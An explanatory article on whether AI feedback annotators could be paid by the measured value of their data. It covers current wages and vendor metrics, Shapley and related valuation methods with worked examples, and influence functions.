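# Paying and crediting AI feedback workers by the measured value of their data

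## What annotators produce, how they are paid now, and the case for paying by value

AI companies train their models partly on the work of paid annotators, also called feedback workers, who compare a model's answers, write better ones, or draw up the criteria for marking them. Annotators usually earn an hourly or per-task rate, set before anyone knows whether their work will improve the model. Several researchers have proposed paying them for the improvement itself. Their proposal relies on data valuation, a branch of machine learning that measures how much each piece or source of training data improved a model.

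### From a judgement to a trained model

A large language model gets its general abilities by learning to predict text, much of it from the web. Human feedback then shapes how the model answers. In the best-known procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two responses to a prompt, which is a question or instruction such as a request to explain a clause in a lease. An annotator reads both responses and picks the better one. The dataset stores this choice as a preference judgement, a record that this person preferred response A to response B for this prompt.

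The developer uses a large number of such judgements to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. No annotator ever supplies that number. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses that people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. In the usual formulation, which goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would choose A:

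P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the annotator chose A is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is about 73%. If the annotator chose B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. This also changes the scores of responses to other prompts, because the same weights produce every score.

In the last stage, the reward model replaces the annotators. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because training can otherwise produce odd outputs that score well but that no person would like. By this point, an annotator's choice of A over B has passed through two rounds of training and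 has only a slight influence on many scores, mixed with the influence of everyone else's choices.

Annotators also write example answers showing how the model should respond. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on these answers, making it more likely to produce similar text. SFT needs no reward model, so the annotators' work affects the finished model more directly, though the examples still have a combined effect.

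Much of the demand for expert work in 2025 and 2026 has been for rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, often with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward for a response as the weighted sum of its scores on the criteria. Suppose a lawyer writes three criteria for a memo: it states the correct filing deadline (5 points), points out that a signature is missing (3 points), and fits on one page (2 points). A memo that meets only the first and third criteria earns 7 out of 10. Another language model usually does the marking, so the lawyer's work ends once the criteria are written. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents training with rubrics as an alternative to preference-based methods and reports that it clearly outperformed training on simple numerical ratings. In other projects, people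 also do the marking. Fortune (2026) reports that contractors for Mercor, a platform that supplies professionals to AI developers, use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at tasks such as drafting a legal brief.

A developer uses a criterion again and again, unlike a preference judgement, so the one-off effort of writing it is a poor guide to how much use it will get. In one small training run, *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, each with an average of 7.44 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria. After it set aside a fifth of the prompts for checking, roughly 2,400 criteria remained for training a small open-weight model. The run made five passes through the data with eight responses per prompt each time, so the judge model applied each criterion to about 40 responses. The marking cost about $12 in total. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass to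 0.825 in the third, then slipped back.

### How vendors set pay

AI developers contract out most of this work. SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies, distinguishes two kinds of vendor. Outsourcing firms such as Appen, Telus Digital and Sama typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service. On platforms such as Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, large pools of online workers take on projects or single tasks. The annotator therefore deals with a vendor, and often with the vendor's subcontractor, while the developer holds the measurements of how the model improved.

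The two basic ways to pay annotators are by the hour and by the task. Mercor advises its clients that a fixed price per task encourages annotators to rush, skim the instructions and skip hard items in favour of easy ones, which skews the data. The price also becomes outdated, because instructions change within weeks and a task that took ten minutes may then take twenty. Hourly pay removes most of these pressures, but annotators gain nothing by working quickly. Mercor recommends hourly pay, at least to begin with, and reports that many leading labs have adopted it. Mercor has a financial interest in this recommendation because it takes a fixed percentage of what annotators earn, but the problems it describes are those one would expect from piece rates in any kind of work.

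Vendors also modify the basic scheme by adding bonuses for volume or for reaching a weekly number of hours, or by capping the paid time for each task. Mercor also describes adjusting per-task pay for quality, which is the closest current practice to paying by value. It warns that this needs an objective quality rating and will likely lead to disputes. Such a rating differs from a contribution score because a reviewer assigns it by comparing the work with the instructions, so careful work can get the top rating without changing the model.

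A vendor's heaviest sanction is to suspend an annotator or drop them from a project, and independent contractors have little protection when that happens. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of annotators for The Verge and wrote, in a passage excerpted by Longreads, that earning decent money depends partly on satisfying each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

### What annotators earn

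The most detailed figures on general annotation work in the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the report in September 2025. The two organisations surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them at length. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks. In the questionnaire, titled *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, TechEquity and AWU-CWA described participation as voluntary and listed building worker power among the survey's aims. Respondents chose to take part, and people with a grievance had more reason to do so. Many respondents worked at Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI. The survey's percentages may therefore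 not hold for US data workers as a whole.

Their median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Independent contractors reported a higher median wage, about $21. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. Just over half of respondents were not paid for the tests that qualify them for a job.

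Expert rates are far higher. Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, has listed work for biologists, Malay speakers and Spanish-speaking programmers at $30 to $50 an hour, according to AFP's report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour this autumn, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives an even higher figure in its title. These rates are advertised or exceptional. Across its 30,000 contractors, Mercor pays a little over $4 million a day, according to a New York Times article in The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $135 per person per day, but the contractors have no fixed hours, so the average can't be converted into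 an hourly wage.

Rates also vary widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily count by the job board AITraining.jobs, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, which the site groups together, platform medians ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. Some of that gap must come from grouping junior and senior roles together, and the figures are for advertised pay, which may differ from what annotators earn. Still, differences this large suggest that an annotator's pay depends heavily on which platform they work through.

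Evidence on pay in poorer countries comes mostly from testimony and press reports. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Medellín who works for five platforms, told AFP that she earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Koebler (2026) reported from Nairobi, in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that Kenyan data labellers often make just a few dollars a day. Time found in 2023 that Sama had paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour after tax to read toxic text for OpenAI, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in every country where it operates. This is hard to check when workers are paid per task, because the hourly equivalent depends on how long each task takes. AFP reported that Remotasks, a Scale subsidiary, paid around one cent for tasks that could take hours.

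### What workers say about the metrics

Vendors already score their annotators on accuracy, speed and agreement with reviewers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked whether employers had clearly stated the metrics for remaining in good standing. Only 14% of respondents found them completely clear, while 50% called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. The sample was self-selected, so the exact percentages are not reliable, but interviewees described the same problem in some detail.

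Several workers said that vendors rejected their tasks without giving a reason, which left them no way to improve. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover the range of AI responses they had to rate. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without any had marked down their work. The worker said that when they appealed, managers called it "a numbers game" and told them that doing more good tasks would bring their average back up. The worker also objected that the company treated subjective projects as objective.

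Time limits can reduce what workers earn. A Telus worker said that a task with a five-minute allowance pays for five minutes even if it takes ten. At Outlier, by one account, a task that runs past its maximum time expires and pays nothing. One project there came close to paying by results. Annotators had two hours to make a model fail, and they earned nothing if it didn't.

Suspension is the metric with the largest consequences. Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. One worker was locked out of Outlier for three months and got back in only because a manager intervened, which led the worker to suspect a baseless automated flag. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's task marketplace MTurk, accepted that platforms withhold reasons to deter scammers but said "we deserve to be told why we are losing our livelihood". A score with a published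 definition, tied to whether the model got better, could look like an improvement, but it would also be another number that a vendor computes and a worker cannot easily check.

### Measuring what a contribution is worth

Any such score requires the developer to decide first what counts as a better model. Researchers express this decision as a utility function, which takes a set of training data and returns a number for how good the resulting model is. For preference judgements, a simple choice is accuracy on held-out judgements. The developer sets aside, say, 1,000 judgements, trains a reward model on the rest, and counts how often it gives the higher score to the response the person preferred. If it does so 670 times, the utility of the training data is 67%. With no training data, the reward model can only guess, so the utility is 50%.

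Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data comes from two annotators, Amina and Ben. A reward model trained on Amina's judgements alone reaches 64%, one trained on Ben's alone reaches 62%, and one trained on both reaches 67%. A person's marginal contribution is the change in utility when their data is added to a given set. Ben's is 3 percentage points if Amina's data is already there (64% to 67%) and 12 points if it is not (50% to 62%), because much of what the model learns from his judgements it also learns from hers. The best-known way to get a single figure is the Shapley value, which averages a person's marginal contribution over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

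James Zou and Amirata Ghorbani brought that method to machine learning, and Stanford HAI's *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021) presents their case for it. In one experiment, they trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures from a Google image search, and it performed terribly. After they scored each picture by its contribution and removed the low-scoring ones, the classifier improved significantly. Zou suggested that such values could become "the basis for compensating data producers and data owners".

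Zou also said explicitly that the value of data depends on the task. Blood sugar readings matter more than blood pressure for predicting diabetes, but the order may well reverse for heart disease. Likewise, if the 1,000 held-out judgements all concern legal questions, an annotator who is good at judging poetry will score close to zero. A developer that trains on rubrics might prefer to measure utility as the average rubric score, which would also affect the measured values. In the run that *Autorubric* describes, the largest gains came on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some factual criteria remained unmet.

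### The argument for paying by value

Discussions of paying for data tend to confuse four things: a contribution score, a price, a wage and credit. A contribution score is a measurement in the units of the utility function, such as Ben's 3 points of accuracy, and it doesn't determine an amount of money. A price is what a buyer pays for a dataset, and it depends on what else is for sale and how much the buyer needs the data. A wage pays for work, usually by the hour, and an employee earns it whether or not the result is useful. Credit is recognition, such as a name in a paper's list of contributors, and need not involve money.

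The price of data, the annotator's wage and the credit she receives can all be unrelated to how much the data improves the model. Imagine that a lawyer spends a day writing a rubric for a task the model already handles perfectly. Every response meets every criterion, so the model learns nothing from the rubric and its contribution is zero. The vendor has still sold it at the agreed price, and the lawyer has still earned a day's wage. A confidentiality agreement may also deny her credit by preventing her from telling her next employer what she did, a complaint that also came up in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviews. Mercor charges the annotator's pay plus a percentage, so the price rises and falls with the wage, and neither depends on what the data did for the model.

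The proposal to pay annotators by measured value ties the wage to the contribution score. Zou and Ghorbani wrote about data in general, including the data that people leave behind when they shop or search, so applying their idea to people who work for a living takes some further steps. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Each annotator's contribution to a model is a definite quantity. Once the developer has fixed the training procedure and the utility function, there is a fact about how much of the model's performance comes from each person's data.
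2. The developer can measure this quantity reliably. Repeating the measurement gives nearly the same figures, at a cost that makes sense next to the wages at stake.
3. Fair pay follows contribution. People who contribute the same amount should earn the same, and those who contribute more should earn more, in proportion.
4. Paying this way leads people to do better work. Annotators who know that their income depends on how much they improve the model will take more care, and will put their effort where the model most needs it.

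The conclusion is that developers and vendors should set annotators' pay, or a substantial part of it, by measured contribution. Fairness and better work are separate reasons to do so. A developer that cares only about data quality could adopt the scheme to encourage better work, and someone who believes that annotators deserve a share of what they help to create could support it even if it didn't change how anyone worked. Both would need a figure for the value of each annotator's contribution.

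## Shapley values and the rules of fair division behind them

The reward model trained on both Amina's and Ben's judgements reached 67% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, so there are 17 points to divide between them. Crediting each person with the gain from their data alone gives 14 + 12 = 26 points, which is too many, while crediting each with the loss from removing their data gives 5 + 3 = 8, which is too few. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide any joint gain so that the shares add up to the total, and most proposals for scoring training data start from it.

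### Averaging over every order of arrival

Let v(S) be the number of points above guessing that a model scores after training on data from the people in set S. Then v is 0 for the empty set, 14 for Amina, 12 for Ben and 17 for the pair. The marginal contribution of person i to a set S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where S ∪ {i} means S with person i added.

The leave-one-out value uses a single marginal contribution, the one a person makes when everyone else's data is already included. It is 5 points for Amina and 3 for Ben. The remaining 9 points come from what the model could have learned from either of them.

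For the Shapley value there are two orders to average. If Amina comes first she adds 14 points and Ben then adds 3. If Ben comes first he adds 12 and Amina adds 5. The averages are 9.5 for Amina and 7.5 for Ben, which sum to 17. For n contributors the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φ_i is the Shapley value of person i. The sum runs over every set S of the other contributors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of people in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S, and the first is the weight of that contribution. The n contributors can arrive in n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The people in S can arrive before i in |S|! ways, and everyone else can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so the weight is the share of all orders in which exactly the people in S precede i. With three contributors, the weight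 is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each of the other two alone, and 1/3 for joining both.

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, ignores the order in which people join and gives every set S the same weight, 1/2^(n−1). It is a person's average marginal contribution if each colleague flips a coin to decide whether to take part. It equals the Shapley value when there are two contributors but can differ when there are three or more.

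All three are semivalues, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on the size of S. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the largest set. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) favours the Banzhaf value because its rankings are the most robust to noise from retraining. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) proposes a family of semivalues that can put more weight on small sets, because adding one data point hardly changes a model already trained on many.

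### The axioms as rules for a pay packet

Shapley derived his formula from a short list of axioms, the conditions that a division should meet. Symmetry requires that two people who add the same amount to every set of colleagues receive the same value. Applied to pay, this means that annotators who contribute equally earn the same, whatever their names, countries or hours. The null player axiom gives zero to anyone whose data never changes the model's performance, so a lawyer whose rubric had no effect on that performance would earn nothing for it.

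Linearity requires that if a developer scores a reward model on legal questions and on medical ones and adds the two scores, each annotator's value for the total equals the sum of their values for the parts. It also means that converting points into dollars at a fixed rate converts everyone's share at that rate. Efficiency requires the values to sum to the whole gain, so the payments add up to exactly the money available. At $100 a point, Amina gets $950 and Ben $750 out of $1,700.

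Shapley proved that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Amina and Ben's 17 points, for example, can be split into three pieces: 14 points that appear whenever Amina's data is present, 12 that appear whenever Ben's is, and −9 that appear only when both are, because their data overlaps. Ben is a null player in Amina's piece, so he gets none of it and, by efficiency, she gets all 14. By the same reasoning, Ben gets all 12 points of his piece. Both play the same role in the overlap piece, so symmetry and efficiency assign −4.5 to each. By linearity, each person's shares are then added, which gives Amina 14 − 4.5 = 9.5 points and Ben 12 − 4.5 = 7.5. Every utility function, for any number of people, splits into pieces of this kind in exactly one way, so the axioms always determine a single division.

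Other conditions lead to the same formula. *Individual contribution and just compensation* (2009) replaces linearity and the null player axiom with the "marginality principle", under which a person's share depends only on their own contribution to output. Only the Shapley value satisfies this principle together with symmetry and efficiency. Stovall (2021) proves in *Fair Compensation* that, when a firm divides its output among workers, the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule under which any two workers affect each other's pay equally. Amina would have had 14 points without Ben, and Ben would have had 12 without Amina, so each reduces the other's share by 4.5 points.

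Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji (2017), in *A Non-Parametric Approach to Testing the Axioms of the Shapley Value*, found that ordinary piece-rate pay in general violates all of these axioms. They also point out that piece rates are attractive because a worker's pay does not depend on what anyone else does. An annotator paid 20 cents a task knows that ten tasks will earn her $2. If she were paid by Shapley value, she could not know what those tasks had earned until everyone else had submitted their work.

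### Three annotators who submit the same judgements

Suppose three annotators work through the same prompts and make identical choices. Any one annotator's judgements would raise the reward model's accuracy by 12 points, and adding the other two sets would not raise it further.

Each of the three annotators comes first in two of the six possible orders of arrival. She adds 12 points when she is first and nothing otherwise, so her Shapley value is 12 × 2/6 = 4. The Banzhaf value averages her contribution over the four sets of colleagues she could join, including the empty set. She adds 12 points only when she joins the empty set, so her value is 12/4 = 3. The three Banzhaf values sum to 9, which leaves 3 of the 12 points unassigned. Each annotator's leave-one-out value is 0 because the model performs just as well without her data, so paying by leave-one-out value would give all three nothing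 for a 12-point improvement.

The totals can also err in the other direction. Suppose the developer trains only on judgements that at least two annotators have made, or only on those that all three have made. The improvement is still 12 points, but the values change:

| Judgements used for training | Shapley, each (total) | Banzhaf, each (total) | Leave-one-out, each (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by at least one annotator | 4 (12) | 3 (9) | 0 (0) |
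| Made by at least two | 4 (12) | 6 (18) | 0 (0) |
| Made by all three | 4 (12) | 3 (9) | 12 (36) |

A vendor that has to distribute a fixed sum for finished work should use the Shapley value, because the Banzhaf and leave-one-out totals can fall short of that sum or exceed it. No other semivalue always adds up to the sum, since Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues whose totals always agree are the same semivalue. The vendor could rescale the Banzhaf values to fit the budget, which here would turn each 3 into a 4, but the rescaled values would no longer obey linearity. An annotator's pay for legal and medical questions taken together could then differ from the sum of her pay for each. Rescaling doesn't help with leave-one-out values of zero, because they stay zero.

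Leave-one-out is better suited to deciding whether to keep someone on. In a perfectly competitive market, as *Individual contribution and just compensation* notes, a labourer's wage equals his marginal product, and nobody has to judge whether that is just. A developer who knew in advance that the three annotators would submit identical judgements would hire only one. But a developer using leave-one-out to dismiss annotators would have to recompute the values after each dismissal, because the last remaining annotator's value is 12.

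Giving each annotator 4 points is still a convention, and not everyone would call it fair. Each annotator did work that could have produced the full 12. If the developer gave all three the same prompts to check their agreement, that decision cut their pay by two-thirds. A fourth identical annotator would reduce everyone's share to 3, so an annotator could also profit by opening a second account and collecting two shares. The example also doesn't favour Shapley over an equal split, which gives 4 each as well. The two methods give different results only when contributions differ, and in those cases most people seem to want something in between.

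### How people divide a reward when asked

de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked impartial participants to divide money among three others, after telling them how much every combination of the three was worth. One version used musicians. A trio earns $900; musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 could earn $600, and 2 and 3 could earn $400. Nobody can play alone. The Shapley values are $400, $300 and $200.

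On average, people's choices satisfied symmetry and additivity (the part of linearity about sums) but clearly broke the null player axiom, because people gave something even to a recipient who added nothing. A mixture of equal split and Shapley value described the averages well, with a weight of about 37% on Shapley when the amounts came from a quiz the recipients had taken. The weight was about 1.5 times as large for the musicians, which implies a split of roughly $355, $300 and $245.

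In a later pair of experiments, *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) tested workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), who belong to the workforce that such a payroll might cover. Seventy-five workers in the first experiment and 74 in the second divided gold among three fictional video game players. In every game of the first experiment, at least 25 workers chose an equal split. In four games of the second, nobody chose the Shapley value. The workers violated both additivity and the null player axiom, and they gave far more weight than the Shapley formula does to what each player could earn alone. De Clippel and Rozen could not have observed that preference, because a lone player earned nothing in their games. D'Eon and Larson's games are closer to annotation work, since an annotator's data is usually worth something on its own.

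Both studies used three players and small or imaginary stakes, and participants were not told how much effort a null player had put in. Even so, the null player axiom failed in both studies. Under that axiom, an annotator would go unpaid for a day's work if their data added no value.

### From dividing profits to valuing data

Two research groups applied the Shapley value to training data in 2019, and both had payment in mind. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) describes a data market that the team was building with a large US hospital. Patients would submit parts of their medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the system had to pass that money to the patients. Efficiency, which the paper calls group rationality, was an obvious requirement because patients would expect to receive the whole payment. Jia's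 plain-language account, *What is my data worth?* (2020), supposes that the model earns a specific profit, so valuing the data means dividing that profit. A reward model earns no separate profit, so anyone paying annotators this way would first need to convert points of accuracy into money.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) also opened *What is your data worth?* by asking how to compensate patients, in this case 1,000 whose records train a model to predict heart disease. In one experiment, they valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer. The Nottingham centre's value was noticeably negative, so on average its data made the model worse. They suggest this was because its patients differed from the rest. Across the country, older people were more likely to be diagnosed, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly.

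An annotator could get a negative score for careful but unusual work. Her employer would then have to charge her or raise her score to zero. Raising it to zero would make the scores add up to more than the total gain, which would violate the efficiency rule.

Ghorbani and Zou wrote, "we do not propose that people should be exactly compensated by their value". They considered the method more useful for the insight it gives, and noted that it leaves out privacy and people's personal connection to their data. Two years later, Zou went further and suggested to Stanford HAI that such values could become a basis for compensation.

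They also claimed that symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity are enough to determine the Shapley value up to a constant multiple. This is wrong, because the leave-one-out and Banzhaf values satisfy all three. Efficiency is also needed, though machine-learning researchers have since argued for dropping it. Kwon and Zou, and Wang and Jia, call it inessential because utility in machine learning is seldom money and because applications such as finding mislabelled examples need only a ranking. Neither reason applies to wages, which are money and can't be set from a ranking alone. Knowing that Amina ranks above Ben does not determine whether she should get $950 or $1,500.

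### The cost of an exact answer

The formula uses v(S) for every set S of contributors, and computing it for each nonempty set requires training a model from scratch. With n contributors there are 2^n − 1 such sets, which means 7 training runs for three annotators, 1,048,575 for 20, and more than a billion for 30.

Researchers therefore estimate the average from a sample of orders. They draw a random order of the contributors, add their data one person at a time, retrain after each addition, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this with new orders and average each person's changes. This average is an unbiased estimate of the person's Shapley value, and its error shrinks as the number of orders grows. To save time, Ghorbani and Zou stop an order early once the model scores about as well as one trained on all the data. The remaining contributors get zero credit for that order.

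Sampling still requires many training runs. According to Jia and colleagues, the number needed to guarantee a given overall accuracy grows like n² log n. For 1,000 contributors that is about 7 million, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the accuracy required. Their alternative trains on random groups of contributors and infers the differences between individuals' values from which groups do well. The number of runs then grows like n (log n)², or about 48,000 for 1,000 contributors, again before multiplying by a constant. That might be feasible for a small classifier, but hardly for a large reward model.

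Replacing the model with a simpler one takes much less computation. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new item from the labels of the most similar training examples, and Jia explains how to compute its exact Shapley values with little more than sorting the training examples by similarity. Her group valued 1.5 million images in a few seconds per test image. However, these values describe contributions to the nearest-neighbour classifier and may not hold for the model the developer uses.

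### Scores from a single training run

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) avoid retraining altogether by calculating each example's Shapley value while the model trains. At each of many small training steps, the computer takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which shows how the model's error on that example would respond to a small change in each weight. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the batch. Wang and colleagues treat each step as a separate game in which the players are the examples in the batch and the gain is the reduction in error on a held-out validation example. Linearity allows them to add up each example's Shapley values from all the steps.

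Because one step changes the weights very little, a simple formula approximates the Shapley value well:

credit for example z at step t ≈ η_t × [gradient of validation error · gradient of error on z]

Here η_t is the step size, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and summing the results. The credit is large when the adjustment that fits the training example also helps with the validation example, and negative when it hurts. A more exact version adds a term for interactions within the batch, which lowers an example's credit when the batch contains near-copies of it.

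They tested both versions on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The simple version took barely longer than ordinary training, and the more exact one took about twice as long. The simple version generally estimated the change in error at a single step to within 10%, and the more exact one to within 4%. About 16% of the training texts had negative values under the more exact version. When the researchers removed these texts and trained again, the model reached the same test error in about 25% fewer steps. So the scores identify harmful data, at least in pretraining on web text and other documents. The experiments did not include preference judgements. The validation examples must be ready before training starts, and the fast calculation assumes a simpler training algorithm than the one most developers use.

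These scores measure something different from the Shapley value of the earlier sections. Retraining measures how much a person's data would matter, on average, to models trained on many different subsets. Wang and colleagues measure its effect on one particular model, which they argue is what people usually care about because companies deploy a particular model. Their calculation also never trains a model without the person's data. At each step, it estimates what would have happened if some of the batch had been missing, but it starts from weights that everyone's data had already shaped. The scores sum to approximately the actual reduction in error, so they divide the full gain, but each person's share depends on the path this training run happened to take.

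A random shuffle of the training data could therefore give two annotators different pay for identical work. Suppose Amina and Ben submit the same judgement and training reaches Amina's copy first. By the time it reaches Ben's, the model has already learned most of what it can from that judgement, so the gradient is smaller and he usually earns less credit. The adjustment for near-copies does not help, because it covers only examples in the same batch. Repeated passes and large numbers of judgements would even out some of this luck, but symmetry would still hold only within each step, not between people whose data arrives at different times.

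### One annotator among thousands

Large annotation projects have thousands of contributors, and in July 2026 a mathematical analysis worked out what happens to Shapley values at that scale. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, keep one contributor's data fixed and add more and more others, drawn independently from the same population. They assume that utility depends smoothly on the average make-up of the pooled data. With n contributors, they prove that person i's Shapley value is close to

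φ_i ≈ (m_i / m̄) × c_i × H/n, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)

Here m_i is the amount of data the person supplies, and m̄ is the average amount per contributor. c_i measures how much the person's data differs from everyone else's in a direction that improves the model. If shifting 1% of the pooled data towards data like hers would raise accuracy by 0.1 points, her c_i is 10 points. H grows roughly like the logarithm of n, so the whole expression shrinks nearly in inverse proportion to n, the number of contributors.

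The harmonic sum H comes from averaging over group sizes. In a group with k colleagues, a person with an average amount of data supplies about 1/k of the total, so she changes the mix by about that fraction. Small groups therefore count more than large ones. With 1,000 annotators, half of H comes from groups of 24 colleagues or fewer, so their Shapley pay would depend largely on how useful each would have been in a hypothetical team of about that size or smaller.

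A contributor whose data matches the population average has a c_i of zero. Her Shapley value need not be zero, but it is of the smaller order 1/n. Weighted by the amount of data people supply, c_i averages to zero across the population, so if some people's data pulls the model in a useful direction, other people's data must pull it the wrong way. When there are enough contributors, the formula gives those other people negative values. An annotator who agrees with the consensus would earn little if paid by Shapley value, although vendors' quality checks tend to reward such agreement.

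These results assume a simplified model of training in which utility depends on the make-up of the data and not directly on its quantity, so doubling everyone's data changes nothing. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't cover utilities that come from complex training procedures. They checked the formula with up to 3,500 simulated contributors and a simple mathematical utility function, without training any models, and they chose the contributor they examined for having unusual data. The exact rate at which values shrink may therefore differ for real reward models. Efficiency alone still requires average values to shrink, because the same gain is divided among more people.

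The shrinkage makes sampling harder, because the error has to be small compared with a value that is approaching zero. To guarantee this for one person, Tamine and colleagues need far more than n²/(log n)² random orders, which is about 21,000 for 1,000 contributors and 1.2 million for 10,000. Their simulation needed fewer than this worst case suggests. The values are still small compared with what a test set can measure. By the formula, an annotator with an average amount of data and a c_i of 10 points has a value of about 0.52 points of accuracy among 100 contributors, 0.075 among 1,000 and 0.01 among 10,000. On a test set of 1,000 held-out judgements, a single judgement changes accuracy by 0.1 points, which is more than her value in either of the two larger groups.

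## Influence functions as a cheaper estimate

Estimating Shapley values usually takes many training runs, but an influence function needs only one trained model. It estimates how that model would have differed if one of its training examples had been left out. The technique comes from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to modern machine learning in 2017.

### How the estimate works

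Training searches for the weights that minimize the average loss, or error, on the training data. The loss is like a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss at that setting. A fully trained model sits at the bottom of a valley, where the pulls of all the training examples on the weights cancel out. Removing one example takes away its pull, which tilts the ground slightly and shifts the lowest point. How far it shifts depends on the valley's curvature, since the same tilt moves the bottom much farther in a shallow valley than in a steep one.

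The last step is to work out what this shift does to the validation loss, the model's error on held-out examples. For a training example z, the estimate is

change in validation loss from removing z ≈ (1/n) · ∇L_val · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and ∇L_val is the gradient of the validation loss. H, the Hessian, is a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe its curvature. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a gradient into a change in the model's parameters. A positive result means the validation loss would rise without z, so z helped the model.

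In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) derive the formula by gradually reducing the weight of z. The result is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the validation loss keeps changing at its initial rate until z is removed. The formula uses loss because loss changes smoothly with the model's weights, whereas accuracy jumps whenever a prediction flips. A developer who paid by influence would therefore pay for reductions in loss, which need not match gains in accuracy.

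### A case to work by hand

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². If the training data is 2, 4 and 6, the best θ is the mean, 4. If the only validation point is 5, the validation loss is ½(4 − 5)² = 0.5.

The gradient is 4 − 6 = −2 on the 6 and 4 − 5 = −1 on the validation point, and the curvature is 1 everywhere. By the formula, removing the 6 should raise the validation loss by (1/3) × (−1) × 1 × (−2) = 0.67. The actual rise is 1.5, because the mean of the remaining points, 2 and 4, is 3, which raises the validation loss from 0.5 to ½(3 − 5)² = 2.

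There are two reasons for the gap. First, the formula uses the curvature from all three numbers, so it moves θ by only 0.67. Removing the 6 leaves the curvature from only two numbers, so θ actually moves by 1. Correcting this raises the estimate to 1. Second, the formula treats the validation loss as a straight line, but the loss gets steeper as θ moves away from 5. This explains the remaining 0.5. Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. With 1,000 copies of each number, the estimate for removing one 6 is within 0.1% of the true value.

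The formula approximates the leave-one-out value because it estimates the effect of removing one example from the full set, so it treats duplicated work as leave-one-out does. If a second annotator also submits a 6, the mean becomes 4.5 and each 6 gets a score of 0.19, down from 0.67. Removing both would raise the validation loss by 1.88, five times the sum of their scores.

Influence scores also can't be used to divide a total gain among training examples. In the original example, the 6 scores 0.67, the 4 scores 0 and the 2 scores −0.67, which add up to zero. The scores always sum to zero at a minimum of the training loss, because the examples' loss gradients cancel there. Large models stop training before they reach a minimum, so their scores cancel only approximately. Even so, if a vendor paid annotators in proportion to raw scores, the negative payments could roughly cancel the positive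 ones.

### Shortcuts for large models

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 42 million adjustable weights, that is about 1.8 quadrillion entries, and the computer would also have to invert the Hessian. Every practical method therefore replaces H⁻¹ with something simpler.

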